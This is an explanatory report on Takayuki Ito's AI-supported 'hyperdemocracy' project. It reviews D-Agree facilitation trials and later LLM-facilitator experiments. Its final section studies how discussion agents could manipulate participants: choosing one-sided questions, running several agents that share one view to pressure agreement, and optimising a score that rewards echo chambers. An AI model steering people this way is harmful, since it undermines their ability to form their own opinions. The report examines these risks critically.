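# Takayuki Ito's case for AI-supported democracy and "hyperdemocracy"

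## What is hyperdemocracy, and why does Ito think democracy needs AI agents?

Hyperdemocracy is Takayuki Ito's proposal for a social network on which citizens and software agents discuss public questions together and look for agreement. An agent here is a program that acts with some independence. It reads what people post, decides whether to respond, and may bargain with other programs. Ito, a Japanese computer scientist and professor at Kyoto University, studies multiagent systems, in which many such programs cooperate or compete. He worked on auctions and automated negotiation before he turned to public discussion.

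Ito's proposal draws on deliberative democracy, the view that collective decisions are better and more legitimate when people have first weighed reasons and alternatives together. This deliberation usually takes place in small groups with a facilitator, who asks questions, encourages people to take part and keeps the discussion on topic without deciding its outcome. Ito wants to make it work for thousands of people at once. He thinks human discussion breaks down at that size, and that AI agents can prevent this.

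### From COLLAGREE to a company

Ito's group first built COLLAGREE, an online forum. In *Augmented Democratic Deliberation* (2022), Ito and his Kyoto colleague Rafik Hadfi mention its use for gathering ideas and planning cities. From October 2015 to March 2021, Ito led a project under CREST, a Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) programme that funds teams of researchers. The project already had a political aim, which Ito described in *Large-scale Consensus Support Systems based on Agent Technologies* as platforms for "the next generation Democracy".

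The project began with human facilitators. In his final report, *エージェント技術に基づく大規模合意形成支援システムの創成*, Ito describes more than fifty experiments, from a large one with the city of Nagoya to small ones on campus, in which people facilitated and the researchers collected the discussions as data. In the third year the team tried argument mining, which extracts claims and the links of support and attack between them, but concluded that this was not enough to guide a conversation. They turned to the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), an older scheme that sorts a discussion into issues, ideas, and arguments for and against, and trained software to find that structure in live text. The resulting system, D-Agree, has a facilitation agent that reads posts in this way and adds its own prompts. In JST's final evaluation, *研究課題別事後評価結果* (2020), reviewers graded the project A+ and noted with approval that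 Ito had started a company.

That company is AgreeBit. According to its *Mission vision*, it was founded in March 2019, two years before the public project ended, with Hideto Kuwahara as chief executive and Ito as a director and chief technology officer. It sells D-Agree as an online service to local governments, companies and schools, according to *AGREEBIT Inc*, from the Japanese trade agency JETRO. One customer is Sapporo, which has used D-Agree to collect opinions on its discount travel pass for older residents, according to AgreeBit's *Blogs classified as announcements*. Ito's team also holds a patent on the method for extracting IBIS structure. He therefore has a commercial interest in the view that large discussions need AI facilitation, and much of the evidence for that view comes from his own group.

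### Three jobs for an agent

The hyperdemocracy project started in October 2020, again with CREST money. Ito's *HyperDemocracy* outlines a social network that serves as "the platform of democracy", in which multiple agents collect opinions and preferences, mediate decisions and interactions, and help people reach a consensus. He also promises that the agents will curb flaming and fake news, and that they will combine the efficiency of machine bargaining with people's sense that the decision is their own. This description has barely changed since. Ito and the project's other lead researchers gave it as a joint statement in *HyperDemocracy* (Ito, Matsuo and colleagues, 2022), and Ito used it again for a July 2025 talk, announced in Mie University's *ハイパーデモクラシーを目指して* (2025).

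The role Ito gives agents changes somewhat between languages. In the English outline, agents "act with human", and a lecture abstract in RIVF's *Keynote Speakers* (2024) has nearly the same phrase. The Japanese abstract for the Mie talk describes agents as people's proxies (*dairi*). The laboratory's own English summary, in Kyoto University's *Research Projects*, also describes them as "acting on behalf of people". A proxy has far more power than a companion, so the Japanese wording is the more ambitious claim, and probably the better guide to what Ito means.

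The definition covers three jobs, which call for different amounts of trust. In an imaginary consultation about a travel pass like Sapporo's, a facilitation agent detects that forty people have complained about the cost and nobody has suggested an alternative, so it posts a question asking for one. If the question is poor, people ignore it. A personal agent belongs to one resident and has learned from talking with her that she would pay more for the pass but would oppose a higher age limit. It can put that position forward when she is not there, but if it has misunderstood her, it adds an opinion that nobody holds to the discussion. A mediating agent searches many such positions for a proposal that most people could accept, perhaps a price that rises with income. Its choice of compromise can shape the outcome.

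The first CREST project supplied the facilitation. The second set out to add the other two jobs, starting with a prototype called X-Agree. Ito (2020), in *ハイパーデモクラシー* ("Hyperdemocracy", the title of all his annual reports on the project), describes an initial design built around the personal agent. A year later, Ito (2021) reported a working prototype. The team had reused modules from D-Agree, which had one shared discussion with a facilitator, and had added a personal page for every user and an interface through which users could interact with their personal agents. The team also began a fact-checking module and connected its agents to the workplace chat services Slack and Teams. The fiscal 2022 report (Ito, 2022) describes a mechanism by which a personal agent draws out its user's preferences and opinions in conversation. None of these reports gives a figure for how accurately it does so.

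Mediation is at an earlier stage. Ito (2025), in *LLMの信念更新による妥協に基づくAIエージェントの自動交渉機構の試作*, presents a prototype in which agents built on large language models negotiate. Each agent has explicit preferences. It predicts the other side's beliefs, revises its own, compromises where it can and tries to persuade the other side on the rest. The paper's sample runs show that the mechanism operates, but not whether citizens would accept the resulting agreements. A separate grant funds Ito's work on algorithms for cases where no acceptable proposal exists at the outset. The aim, according to the Kyoto University project list, is for agents to "reach creative agreements that even humans do not notice".

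### The scaling argument

Hadfi and Ito's 2022 paper gives the fullest explanation of why they think democracy needs AI agents. It starts from the premise that every citizen should be able to join the discussion and so influence the decision. Wide participation produces "countless interactions", as some people want to adjust a proposal gradually, others bring their own, and others criticise existing ones. With so many interactions, people are unlikely to get equal time to raise issues, develop ideas, receive feedback or judge new options. Giving everyone the same influence would take a great deal of time and energy. The tedium puts people off, and once they leave, the discussion is unfair to them. Language barriers and problems that span several disciplines make matters worse.

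As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people each write five posts, and each post takes 30 seconds to read. Reading all 5,000 posts would take each person about 42 hours, a full working week. With 10,000 people, each would need about 417 hours. In general, if *n* people write *p* posts each and a post takes *s* seconds to read, the reading time in seconds is *n × p × s* per person and *n² × p × s* for the group, so doubling the number of participants quadruples the group's total. Replies would add to this. If each of the 1,000 people answered one post in a hundred, there would be 50,000 more posts to read.

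Nobody will do this, so some posts get more attention than others. Someone who spends an hour on the discussion can read 120 posts, or 2.4 per cent of them. If everyone chose their 120 at random, each post would get about 24 readers. But if everyone reads the 120 posts at the top of the page, those posts get a thousand readers each and the other 4,880 get none. People whose posts go unread have little reason to come back.

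Human facilitators could help, but the paper gives less evidence about them. Hadfi and Ito do not count facilitators or estimate what they cost. They observe that Regulation Room, a Cornell University project that helped members of the public comment on proposed regulations, relied heavily on human mediation and so cannot be a general template for automatic deliberation. The shortage of facilitators is an inference, though the arithmetic supports it. A lone facilitator would need the same 42 hours just to read the posts. Splitting the participants into a hundred groups of ten would cut each person's reading to 25 minutes, but the organisers would have to find a hundred facilitators, and each participant would hear from only nine of the other 999.

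What Hadfi and Ito propose is to measure deliberation and let agents increase it. Their software would turn a discussion into a graph in which every post carries its time, its author and its IBIS type. It would then look for feedback loops, meaning chains of posts on one topic through which people answer each other and may change their minds. The score for a discussion graph *G* on a topic *T* is

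Δ(*G*, *T*) = Σ *I*(*C*₁; … ; *C*ₙ | *T*, Θ)

where the sum runs over all the loops, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the texts of the posts in a loop, and Θ is the set of IBIS types. *I* stands for conditional mutual information, a statistical measure of how far knowing some of the posts helps to predict the others once topic and type are fixed. Agents would add posts wherever these raise the score. If one person raises an issue, a second offers an idea and a third objects, an agent would write a fourth post underneath that takes up all three, in the hope of bringing the first person back in.

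Hadfi and Ito offered this as a "blue sky" idea, without an experiment. It could worsen the problem they started from, because an agent that adds posts gives people more to read. Connected talk also raises the score whether or not it is any good, and they concede that loops can turn into endless arguments or echo chambers. Later experience supported part of this concern. After trials in Indonesia with 300 to 500 people, Ito (2024) reported in *ハイパーデモクラシー* that AI agents talking among themselves had got in the way of human participation.

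An agent can cut the 42 hours only by selecting or summarising posts. Software can certainly read all 5,000, and this is the strongest part of Ito's case. But a participant with 25 minutes still sees only about 50 posts, or a page of summary, chosen by the agent. Attention is still unequal, though software now determines what gets noticed, rather than the accidents of a web page. That may well be an improvement, since a designer can instruct software to look for neglected opinions. No participant can check the result alone without doing the reading that the agent was meant to save, but a group could. If each of the 1,000 people read 50 posts drawn at random, every post would have about ten human readers, enough to notice if a common complaint were missing from the summary. The scaling argument is therefore a good case for machine reading, but a weaker one for relying on a machine's summary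 without a check of this kind.

### How the plan differs from earlier platforms

Ito knew the main alternatives first-hand from two periods at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with Thomas Malone and Mark Klein, whose work there produced Climate CoLab and the Deliberatorium. Climate CoLab gathered proposals on climate change from thousands of people around the world. In his outline, Ito distinguishes his plan from both projects because neither assumes AI or multiple agents. In practice, the Deliberatorium's users must learn to enter their ideas directly into a structured map of the argument, whereas D-Agree's users write as they like and software finds the structure.

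His treatment of Deliberative Polling is less satisfying. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, have them talk in small moderated groups, and survey their opinions before and after. Ito accepts that the method is effective and says that researchers have lately tried chatbots as simple moderators in it. He objects that those chatbots, unlike his agents, do not work from the semantic structure of the discussion. This difference is one of technique and may be shrinking, since other groups can now use the same language models. He does not mention a deeper difference, which is that Deliberative Polling avoids the reading problem by inviting a few hundred people to speak for the rest. The scaling argument therefore does not answer someone who is content with a well-drawn sample. It also needs the premise that everyone should be able to take part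 themselves, which Hadfi and Ito assume without defending.

Ito also mentions PERSUADER and JUDGE, earlier AI programs that used past cases to support agreement. They worked in narrow domains and were not designed for crowds on the internet. Ito thinks argumentation theory (the mathematics of arguments) and mechanism design (the mathematics of decision rules) have stayed too theoretical, and he wants to apply them and commercialize the result.

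### Where the project stands

Akiko Aizawa (2025), in *「信頼される AI システムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価用資料*, put the hyperdemocracy project's budget at 387 million yen, the largest among the twelve projects she supervises. Projects in its cohort had terms of five and a half years from October 2020, so its funding would end in March 2026.

By fiscal 2023, the team had met its mid-term targets of one prototype and at least three trials in society. In *ハイパーデモクラシー*, Ito (2023) wrote that rapid progress in language models had made the platform better than planned and let the group concentrate on using agents in real settings. He added that larger randomised trials would follow. The Indonesian trials took place the next year. Of the three jobs, only facilitation has become an established product. Kobe and Sakai adopted the discussion system in fiscal 2022, before Sapporo did.

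In *研究領域「信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術」中間評価（課題評価）結果* (2023), JST's reviewers were broadly pleased with Ito's project but asked him to clarify what problem "better" consensus-building is meant to solve, how anyone could assess it objectively, and what the project's final goal was. These are fair questions for a project that promises better consensus, and Ito himself lists "What is consensus?" among his current research questions. By fiscal 2024, his team had a language model that automatically scored the quality of a discussion, using an index developed with the project's social scientists. The index covers how people argue, but judging whether they reach a better agreement would need a different measure.

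## Have AI facilitators made discussions larger and more inclusive?

AI facilitators usually get people to write more. There is much less evidence that they make participation more equal, and almost none about discussions too large for people to run. Most of Ito's own evidence comes from trials of D-Agree, whose agent used older technology than today's large language models.

### How D-Agree guides a discussion

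*Argumentative Conversational Agents for Online Discussions* (Hadfi, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2021) describes the cycle in detail. The software arranges the posts in a tree, with each reply under the post it answers. A neural network labels each sentence as an issue, an idea, a pro or a con, the four elements of IBIS. The agent then looks for a gap in the tree, chooses a sentence template to suit it, fills in a name or phrase from the post and publishes the result as a reply. In this version, the agent waited for four new messages before it joined in.

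Suppose a resident writes that the streets around the market flood every spring. The network labels this an issue. Nobody has offered an idea yet, so the agent asks how the city might deal with the flooding. A second resident suggests clearing the drains in February. This idea has no arguments yet, so the agent asks about its drawbacks, and a third resident points out that the city has no spare crew in winter. The agent can do this without any knowledge of drains, but it cannot tell a good idea from a bad one. If the network had mislabeled the second post as another issue, the agent would have asked for an idea that was already there.

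Organisers can also change the agent's policy. It can keep asking for more ideas and comments under a brainstorming policy, or reply to posts with few likes under a voting policy so that people look at them again. The voting policy comes closest to solving the problem of neglected opinions, but Hadfi and colleagues used a third policy, aimed at consensus, in their experiments.

IBIS suits this kind of work because it gives open questions a place of their own, so software can detect when one has no answer. An ordinary argument map records which claims support or attack which others. That works for debating an existing proposal, but an open question is not a claim and has no natural place on the map. Ito adds in his final report on the first CREST project that nearly all current facilitation techniques go back to IBIS, and that deep learning could extract its structure accurately without much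 difficulty.

Language models have since removed the need for templates, because they can respond to what a person wrote and judge whether a reply would help. Ito's group has also moved in this direction. In *An Automated Multi-Phase Facilitation Agent Based on LLM*, Dong, Ding and Ito present a language-model facilitator with "inclusive facilitation" as an explicit aim.

### Nagoya and Hamaoka

In fiscal 2018 the city of Nagoya consulted residents on the interim draft of its next comprehensive plan through town meetings in every ward and online discussions on D-Agree. Ito's team used the online discussions to compare D-Agree's facilitation agent with human facilitators. Ito, Suzuki and colleagues (2020), in *D-Agree*, concluded that the agent "worked well compared with human facilitators". The main paper on the trial is Ito, Hadfi and Suzuki (2021), *An Agent that Facilitates Crowd Discussion*.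 Summarising that paper in *Conversational AI as a Facilitator Improves Participant Engagement and Problem-Solving*, Sahab, Haqbeen and Ito (2024) say the agent was more successful than human facilitators at stimulating participation.

In his final report, Ito singles out the number of posts, which rose with the agent's support. Post counts are a reasonable test of whether an agent can keep people talking, but a poor test of whether it can replace a facilitator, who sometimes needs to slow an argument down or persuade a talkative person to listen. Ito also sat on the city's expert panel on the plan, so he was advising on the consultation while testing his own tool in it.

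A smaller trial had a better design. In May 2019 a team from Shizuoka University organised a discussion in Hamamatsu about restarting the Hamaoka nuclear plant and obtaining local consent. They modelled it on a mini-public, a small group chosen to resemble the wider population. Some people met face to face, some used an online forum with D-Agree's agent, and some used an ordinary online forum. With similar people in each group, comparing the meeting with the ordinary forum would show the effect of going online, and comparing the two forums would show the effect of the agent.

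Ito reports the outcome in a single sentence of his final report. The formats differed in who took part and in how opinions changed, but he gives no figures and does not say which format did better. If the groups were made up of different kinds of people, that alone could explain some of the difference in opinion change.

### The Afghan trials

Kabul had good reasons to hold public discussions online, with or without an AI facilitator. Haqbeen, Sahab and colleagues (2021), in *Using Decision Support System to Enable Crowd Identify Neighborhood Issues*, explain that public meetings nearly always take place in mosques and that powerful men dominate them, which keeps out women and religious minorities. Poor security makes any gathering harder. After 18 months, the city's D-Agree programme had more than 12,000 members and had held 119 discussions.

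In his final report, Ito credits online discussion, not the agent, with allowing Afghan men and women to take part alike. He is right, because a forum without the agent would also have let women join the discussion without attending the meeting in the mosque. But "alike" overstates women's participation, since only 16.9 per cent of the programme's members were women.

In the largest Kabul trial, Hadfi and colleagues tested the agent's effect by leaving it off for the first half and turning it on for the second. The 1,076 registrants, 76 of them women, discussed development goals and civic participation from 20 January to 18 March. Ideas and pros rose in the second half, while issues and cons fell. (The paper's abstract reports a rise in issues, which its results contradict.) The average wait between posts fell from 2,017 seconds to 381.

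That last figure sounds like people answering each other faster, but it measures something simpler. For a day with *n* posts at times *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the average wait is

*r* = [(*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₂) + … + (*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋₁)] / (*n* − 1) = (*t*ₙ − *t*₁) / (*n* − 1)

The average wait between posts depends only on the length of the day's activity and the number of posts, because the times in the middle cancel out. Over a ten-hour day, an average wait of 2,017 seconds means about 19 posts, and 381 seconds means about 95. The forum became busier, possibly because of the agent, publicity, or there being more to reply to by the second month.

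A trial with 188 people in two Kabul districts gives a clearer sign that the prompts changed what people wrote. Haqbeen, Ito and Sahab (2021), in *AI-based Mediation Improves Opinion Solicitation in a Large-scale Online Discussion*, asked residents about the problems they faced. Residents listed problems at first, then turned to solutions once the agent began posting. The shift is encouraging but also awkward, because the organisers had wanted to learn the scale of the problems, and an agent that hurries people towards solutions could leave a city with an incomplete list of them.

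Sahab and colleagues repeated the before-and-after design in Kabul, Herat, Mazar-i-Sharif, Kandahar and Jalalabad in January and February 2022, a few months after the Taliban took power. They recruited 749 people through Facebook and asked them about each city's opportunities and challenges, for 15 days without the agent and then 15 with it. Posts per person rose significantly (*t*(744) = −4.330, *p* < .001). If the two phases had similar numbers of people, the increase was about a third of a standard deviation. The difference between phases accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in the combined counts of issues, ideas, pros and cons (partial η² = .080), a moderate effect. Ideas, pros and cons all increased, but issues did not increase significantly (*p* = .150).

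These effects are respectable, but they cannot be confidently attributed to the agent under this design. All five cities switched it on together, so the effect of anything else that changed around 27 January could be mistaken for the agent's. D-Agree also both prompted people for ideas and used its own classifier to identify and count them. Some participation was very unequal, with three people in Kabul writing 105, 122 and 171 posts when the mean was 2.9, although leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Sahab and colleagues estimated from nicknames that about 15 per cent of participants were women, but did not report whether the agent affected women and men differently.

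### Did the agent help women?

Hadfi, Okuhara and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised experiment, reported in *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates*. They had 240 Afghans discuss the fall of Kabul, in English, for two hours in groups of four. Groups were women-only, men-only or mixed, with or without an agent, so there were about ten of each kind. Everyone was online, so a difference between otherwise similar groups suggests the agent had an effect.

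In women-only groups, women with an agent produced more ideas than women without one (*p* < .0001) and used a more varied vocabulary (*p* < .01). The text gives significance levels but not the number of extra ideas, so the size of the gain is harder to judge.

Mixed groups are the harder test, because women are usually excluded in men's company. In these groups, the researchers programmed the agent to respond more favourably to women's posts. Women exchanged more messages with others, but Hadfi and colleagues report that they did not contribute significantly more ideas or arguments than women in mixed groups without an agent. Women with an agent gave more supporting arguments in women-only groups than in mixed ones (*p* < .01). On this evidence, an agent can encourage women in women-only groups, but it does not make up for the effect of men's presence.

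The participants were also an unusual group. About 10,000 people answered the recruitment survey, and the researchers chose the final 240 partly on knowledge tests and spoken or written English. All were between 20 and 30 and had been to college. According to the paper, 23 per cent of Afghan women could read in 2021, and the internet reached 18 per cent of the country in 2020. Hadfi and colleagues suggest adding Dari, installing internet access in neighbourhood halls and having people pass on the views of those who cannot write. These changes would probably do more for inclusion than a better agent, though the last would bring back human intermediaries, whom the agent was supposed to make less necessary.

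### What a better measure would need

Even a fair count of posts would not show whether people gave better reasons or had more influence. Kabul's municipality agreed to consider residents' suggestions in its plans, but a rise in women's posts does not show whose suggestions the municipality adopted.

The hyperdemocracy project addresses the first half of this problem with its Discussion Quality Index, which automatically scores how people argue. The index measures something closer to the purpose of deliberation than the volume of text or Hadfi and Ito's score for connected posts.

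An automatic score needs checking against human judgement, and people do not always agree either. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on group decisions, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, in which two people independently coded a sample of the messages by function, such as giving information or agreeing on a choice. Their agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Judging the quality of a reason is harder than judging whether someone has given one. Human checks matter more if one language model guides the discussion and another marks it, since both may be biased towards the same style of argument. No index of discussion quality can measure the discussion's influence, which depends on what officials do afterwards.

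### Whose way of arguing?

Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles (2025), in *From Divergence to Consensus*, report that Dong, Ito's co-author on the newer facilitator, criticised IBIS-based agents for ignoring participants' characteristics, which makes the discussion less inclusive, and for sending unnatural-sounding messages, which puts people off replying. A language model can improve the wording, but taking account of people's differences is harder because the agent first has to know about them. Sahab and colleagues decided not to ask for personal details in 2022 because the question might have frightened people away. The women's study, by contrast, labelled everyone "Mr." or "Ms.", so the men in mixed groups could see which posts came from women. A forum that hid gender might have lowered the inhibition that the agent was meant to counteract.

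In *Reason against the machine?*, Shortall, Itten and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on mass online deliberation. They found that designers had mostly looked for technical ways to handle more people, and had tested their platforms on a small and atypical part of the world's population, with little attention to gender, culture or existing inequality. Hadfi and colleagues acknowledge in their study of women that "western cultural standards are predominantly adopted in deliberation research".

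The concession applies to D-Agree itself. Its agent is built for discussions in which people name a problem, propose an answer and then argue openly for or against it. Hadfi and colleagues suggest that Afghan women in mixed groups may hold back issues and cons in particular, because questioning or attacking a position can look like a challenge to men's authority. So when the agent asks a woman for the drawbacks of a man's idea, it asks for the kind of remark that may be riskiest for her to make. Translating the prompt into Dari would not solve this. A facilitator who knew the group might invite her to speak first, or ask for her view in private.

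### Tests of newer facilitators

Since 2025, several research teams outside Ito's group have tested language-model facilitators in randomised experiments. Of these studies, *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) tested the method most like D-Agree's search for gaps. The bot compared a ten-minute discussion of AI in healthcare with a list of arguments gathered from 66 experts, and added a missing argument after two, five and eight minutes. In the first experiment (1,786 people), groups with the bot mentioned an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. The second experiment (2,611 people) found a similar gain. Some of the gain may come from people taking up the bot's three suggestions. Participation was no more balanced with the bot, and in the second experiment people in groups with the bot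 felt they had less opportunity to contribute.

Google DeepMind researchers found an even sharper contrast between how inclusive a discussion felt and how evenly people took part. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three divide money among charities. Participants preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive. Yet in the larger of two studies, with 675 people, the variance in how often members spoke was 2.22 without a facilitator and 2.39 or 2.14 with one, depending on its instructions. People also wrote slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", which is a good reason not to judge an agent by a satisfaction survey.

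The most encouraging result for inclusion comes from a Microsoft study, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). In it, 281 groups of five each had to choose one of three imaginary cities to host a sporting event, and each member held different facts about the cities. Some groups had no help, some saw a single reminder to share information, some had a human facilitator and some had OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o increased the engagement of the least active members, and groups shared more information. But neither human nor AI facilitation significantly improved the final choice. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so the experiment does not show how GPT-4o compares with professionals.

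Córdova and colleagues found that a facilitator based on GPT-5 did improve decisions on a similar puzzle. Of the 92 groups of three with the facilitator, 57 per cent unanimously chose the best job candidate, compared with 33 per cent of the 46 groups without it. The facilitator was not given the answer. It posted only when it judged that a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a counter-argument would be useful, whereas Alsobay and colleagues' model posted every 90 seconds. The newer model, the better timing or the counter-arguments may explain the improvement. The inequality in how much people wrote was about the same with and without the facilitator, so groups can evidently make better decisions without participating more equally.

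A more capable model does not guarantee good facilitation, either. *Facilitating Automated Online Consensus Building through Parallel Thinking* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 48 people in which a language model took on six facilitation roles. The model received more mixed ratings than a simple facilitator that posted three messages, partly because it intervened at the wrong moments and failed to follow the discussion's stage.

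All these experiments used groups of three to five people, so they provide little evidence about the scaling argument. Ito's trials were larger, but perhaps not large enough to test it. Shortall and colleagues cite an estimate of one human moderator for every 20 users, which would mean 37 moderators for the five-city study. But at about three posts each, its 749 participants would have written only about 14 posts a day in each city, which one person could read in seven minutes. To test whether an agent makes larger discussions possible, Ito would need a discussion too large for people to manage themselves, with some participants randomly assigned to go without the agent.

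## Could the agents manipulate the people they help?

Agents that guide a discussion can influence what people conclude without stating anything false. Ito treats changed opinions as a sign that his agents are useful, but he has published little about why those opinions changed.

### The promise to cure social media

In his outline of the project, Ito lists flaming, fake news, group polarisation and gerrymandering as problems of social networks. He writes that his agents "will solve these problems" by working with people, but he does not explain how. His group's other work contains partial answers for two of the four problems.

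Flaming is a burst of hostile posts, often aimed at one person. During the first CREST project, Ito's team built a function to predict it, according to JST's mid-term evaluation. A prediction could give a facilitator time to step in, but the reviewers do not report how accurate the predictions were or what the agent would do after making one.

To counter fake news, Hadfi and Ito include a fact-checker that compares claims with "ground truths". It could check a claim about what a travel pass costs the city, if the budget is public, but it could not settle whether the pass is unfair to younger workers. The team later began work on a fact-checking module, but Dong still lists rumours and misinformation among the main problems facing online discussion in *The Multi-agent System based on LLM for Online Discussions*.

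Group polarisation occurs when people who lean the same way talk together and end up with more extreme views. Exposing them to opposing views, an obvious remedy, can increase polarisation instead. Hadfi and Ito cite research by Christopher Bail and colleagues on how this happens on social media, and they list polarisation as a possible effect of their own agents.

Gerrymandering normally means drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party, which no discussion agent can prevent. Ito does not define the word, but he lists it as a problem of social networks, so he may mean what researchers call information gerrymandering, in which the connections between users give them a false picture of what others think. Suppose 50 of 100 residents support a plan but are followed mostly by one another, while the 50 opponents have followers on both sides. Opponents see little support and supporters see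 plenty of opposition, so the plan looks less popular than it is. An agent that chooses what each person reads could correct this distortion, but it could also cause it.

Hokkaido University, a partner in the project, mentions only flare-ups and fake news in its description. This narrower description is closer to what the team has begun to build.

### A score that can reward repetition

Hadfi and Ito's deliberation score adds up the information that the posts in each feedback loop share on a topic. Their agents would try to raise this score, so it matters which kind of post raises it most.

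Suppose people are discussing a late-night bus. Aiko asks how the city can keep it running (an issue), Ben suggests a higher fare after nine o'clock (an idea), and Chie objects that hospital cleaners could not afford it (a con). The software checks that the posts are close enough in meaning to form a loop. The agent then replies to Chie with a fourth post that takes account of the other three. It might ask, "How would a higher fare affect hospital cleaners?" or "Could the hospital help to pay for the bus?" The second question is more useful, but the first may well score higher because it is easier to predict from the posts above it. If the second is too far from Chie's post in meaning, it falls outside the loop and scores nothing.

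A simplified calculation shows how strong this incentive could be. Mutual information has several extensions to more than two posts, and Hadfi and Ito do not specify which they intend. One common choice is total correlation:

*TC* = *H*(*C*₁) + … + *H*(*C*ₙ) − *H*(*C*₁, …, *C*ₙ)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. Suppose each post makes one of four equally likely points, so its entropy is 2 bits. Three unrelated posts score 6 − 6 = 0, while three posts that always make the same point score 6 − 2 = 4. If an agent repeats that point in a fourth post, the score rises to 8 − 2 = 6, but if it makes an unrelated point, the score stays at 8 − 4 = 4. In general, *n* people repeating one another score 2(*n* − 1) bits, the maximum for posts of this kind, so on this reading a perfect echo chamber counts as perfect deliberation.

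Hadfi and Ito want to guard against echo chambers by establishing when opinions will settle. They propose to extend the Markov convergence theorem, which gives conditions under which a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities approaches the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. Suppose that in each round of discussion 10 per cent of a plan's supporters turn against it and 20 per cent of its opponents start to support it. Support will approach 20 / (10 + 20), or 67 per cent, whether it began at 5 or 95 per cent. If an agent's prompts raise the second rate from 20 to 30 per cent, support will approach 75 per cent.

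In this model, the outcome depends entirely on what influences people during the discussion, which can include an agent. Real people do not change their minds at fixed rates, but the example still shows why stable opinions are not a reliable sign of good deliberation.

Hadfi and Ito also ask whether people should entrust deliberation to agents at all, because malicious bots have damaged the reputation of social bots. They suggest "Proofs of Trust", a mechanism for establishing trust before or during a discussion, and call for regulation, but develop neither idea. Their score is untested, and it would be safer if it rewarded new arguments as well as connected ones.

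### What the trials found about influence

The Indonesian trials are the project's most direct evidence that its agents can change minds. Ito reports four trials, with 300 to 500 people, in which agents with different abilities supported the discussion. Some participants changed their opinions after talking with agents, and some agreed with an opinion an agent had put forward. He concludes that having agents join discussions has value. But he does not report how many people changed their minds, in which direction, or whether they would have done so after talking only with other people.

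These agents also had a different role from D-Agree's original facilitator, which asks questions and takes no position. When agents do take positions, their number matters too. In an experiment reported in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people discussed social issues with either one agent or several. Several agents made people feel more pressure to agree and changed their opinions more, even though the content of the conversation was the same, so better arguments cannot explain the difference. An organiser could therefore gain influence by running five agreeable-sounding agents that share one view, without adding any new arguments.

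Ito's group has studied opinion change directly. In *Examining the Influence of Agents on Human Decision-Making*, Okuhara, Sugawara and colleagues (2023) set out to test whether people in an online debate understand an agent's opinion and change their own as a result. They say it is crucial to know which interventions are effective. An intervention can be effective in this sense whether the agent's opinion is right or wrong.

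*Assessing the Impact of AI-mediation on Changing Extreme Perception in Online Discussion* (2024) describes an experiment in Afghanistan in which 168 people of conservative, moderate and liberal views spent three days in discussions with or without an AI mediator. The mediator affected how participants saw it as a facilitator, but it left their positions on democracy, gender equality and interethnic marriage largely unchanged, possibly because its replies lacked local knowledge and a human touch.

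That result is some reassurance that a chatbot cannot easily shift deep convictions, although an experiment of this size could miss small effects. The experiment's purpose is less reassuring, because the researchers wanted to see whether AI mediation could moderate people's views and had chosen the desired direction beforehand. Many readers will share their support for democracy and gender equality, but a government with other aims could give a similar mediator the opposite task.

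The most favourable evidence concerns prejudice between ethnic groups. In *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan*, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2024) recruited 128 Pashtuns, Tajiks and Hazaras in 2022 and divided them into 32 groups of four, each with two Pashtuns and two people from another ethnic group. D-Agree's agent joined 24 of the groups, and the other eight had no agent. Each group spent two hours on a proposal for Afghanistan's frozen assets, then three days on a policy for informal settlements.

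The researchers measured prejudice on a scale from 1 (accepting someone from the other group as a spouse) to 7 (wanting to exclude them from the country). The average fell from 3.04 to 2.78 with the agent and rose from 2.50 to 3.00 without it. The difference between these trends was significant (*p* = .012), as was a similar difference for anxiety about contact with the other group (*p* = .040).

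The prejudice result is weaker than it looks, because about two-thirds of the agent's relative advantage comes from prejudice rising in the groups without it. Those groups started with lower prejudice, and both sets of groups may have just drifted back towards the average. They ended only 0.22 points apart. On anxiety, they finished almost level, at 1.17 and 1.20 on a five-point scale. The analysis also treated participants as independent, although people in a group of four affect one another. With only eight groups in the comparison, one hostile conversation could noticeably change the result.

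It is also unclear how the agent reduced prejudice. Sahab and colleagues tried three versions, one that responded to all kinds of posts, one that prompted for issues and one that prompted for ideas, and found no significant difference between them. They suggest that participants may have seen the agent as an authority connected to the research institution, but they did not test this. If so, people became more tolerant, or at least reported more tolerance, because an authority was present and not because an argument convinced them, though that may still be a good outcome.

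### When influence becomes manipulation

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This distinction is fairly easy to apply to an agent that makes claims, but harder to apply to a facilitator, which can mislead people through its choice of questions.

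Suppose a city must raise either the price of its travel pass or the age limit. An agent could keep asking residents for the merits of a higher price and the drawbacks of a higher age limit. Each question would be reasonable and each answer might be true, but the resulting list of reasons would be one-sided. Residents could inspect each reason, but they could see the pattern in the agent's questions only if they followed the whole discussion.

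A better test is whether people would keep their new opinions after full disclosure. After the discussion, organisers could show people the agent's instructions and the arguments it left out, then ask for their opinions again. People who kept their new views would have good reason to call the change their own. Ito does not report such a test in the Indonesian trials, so the changes of opinion he describes could have come from either persuasion or manipulation.

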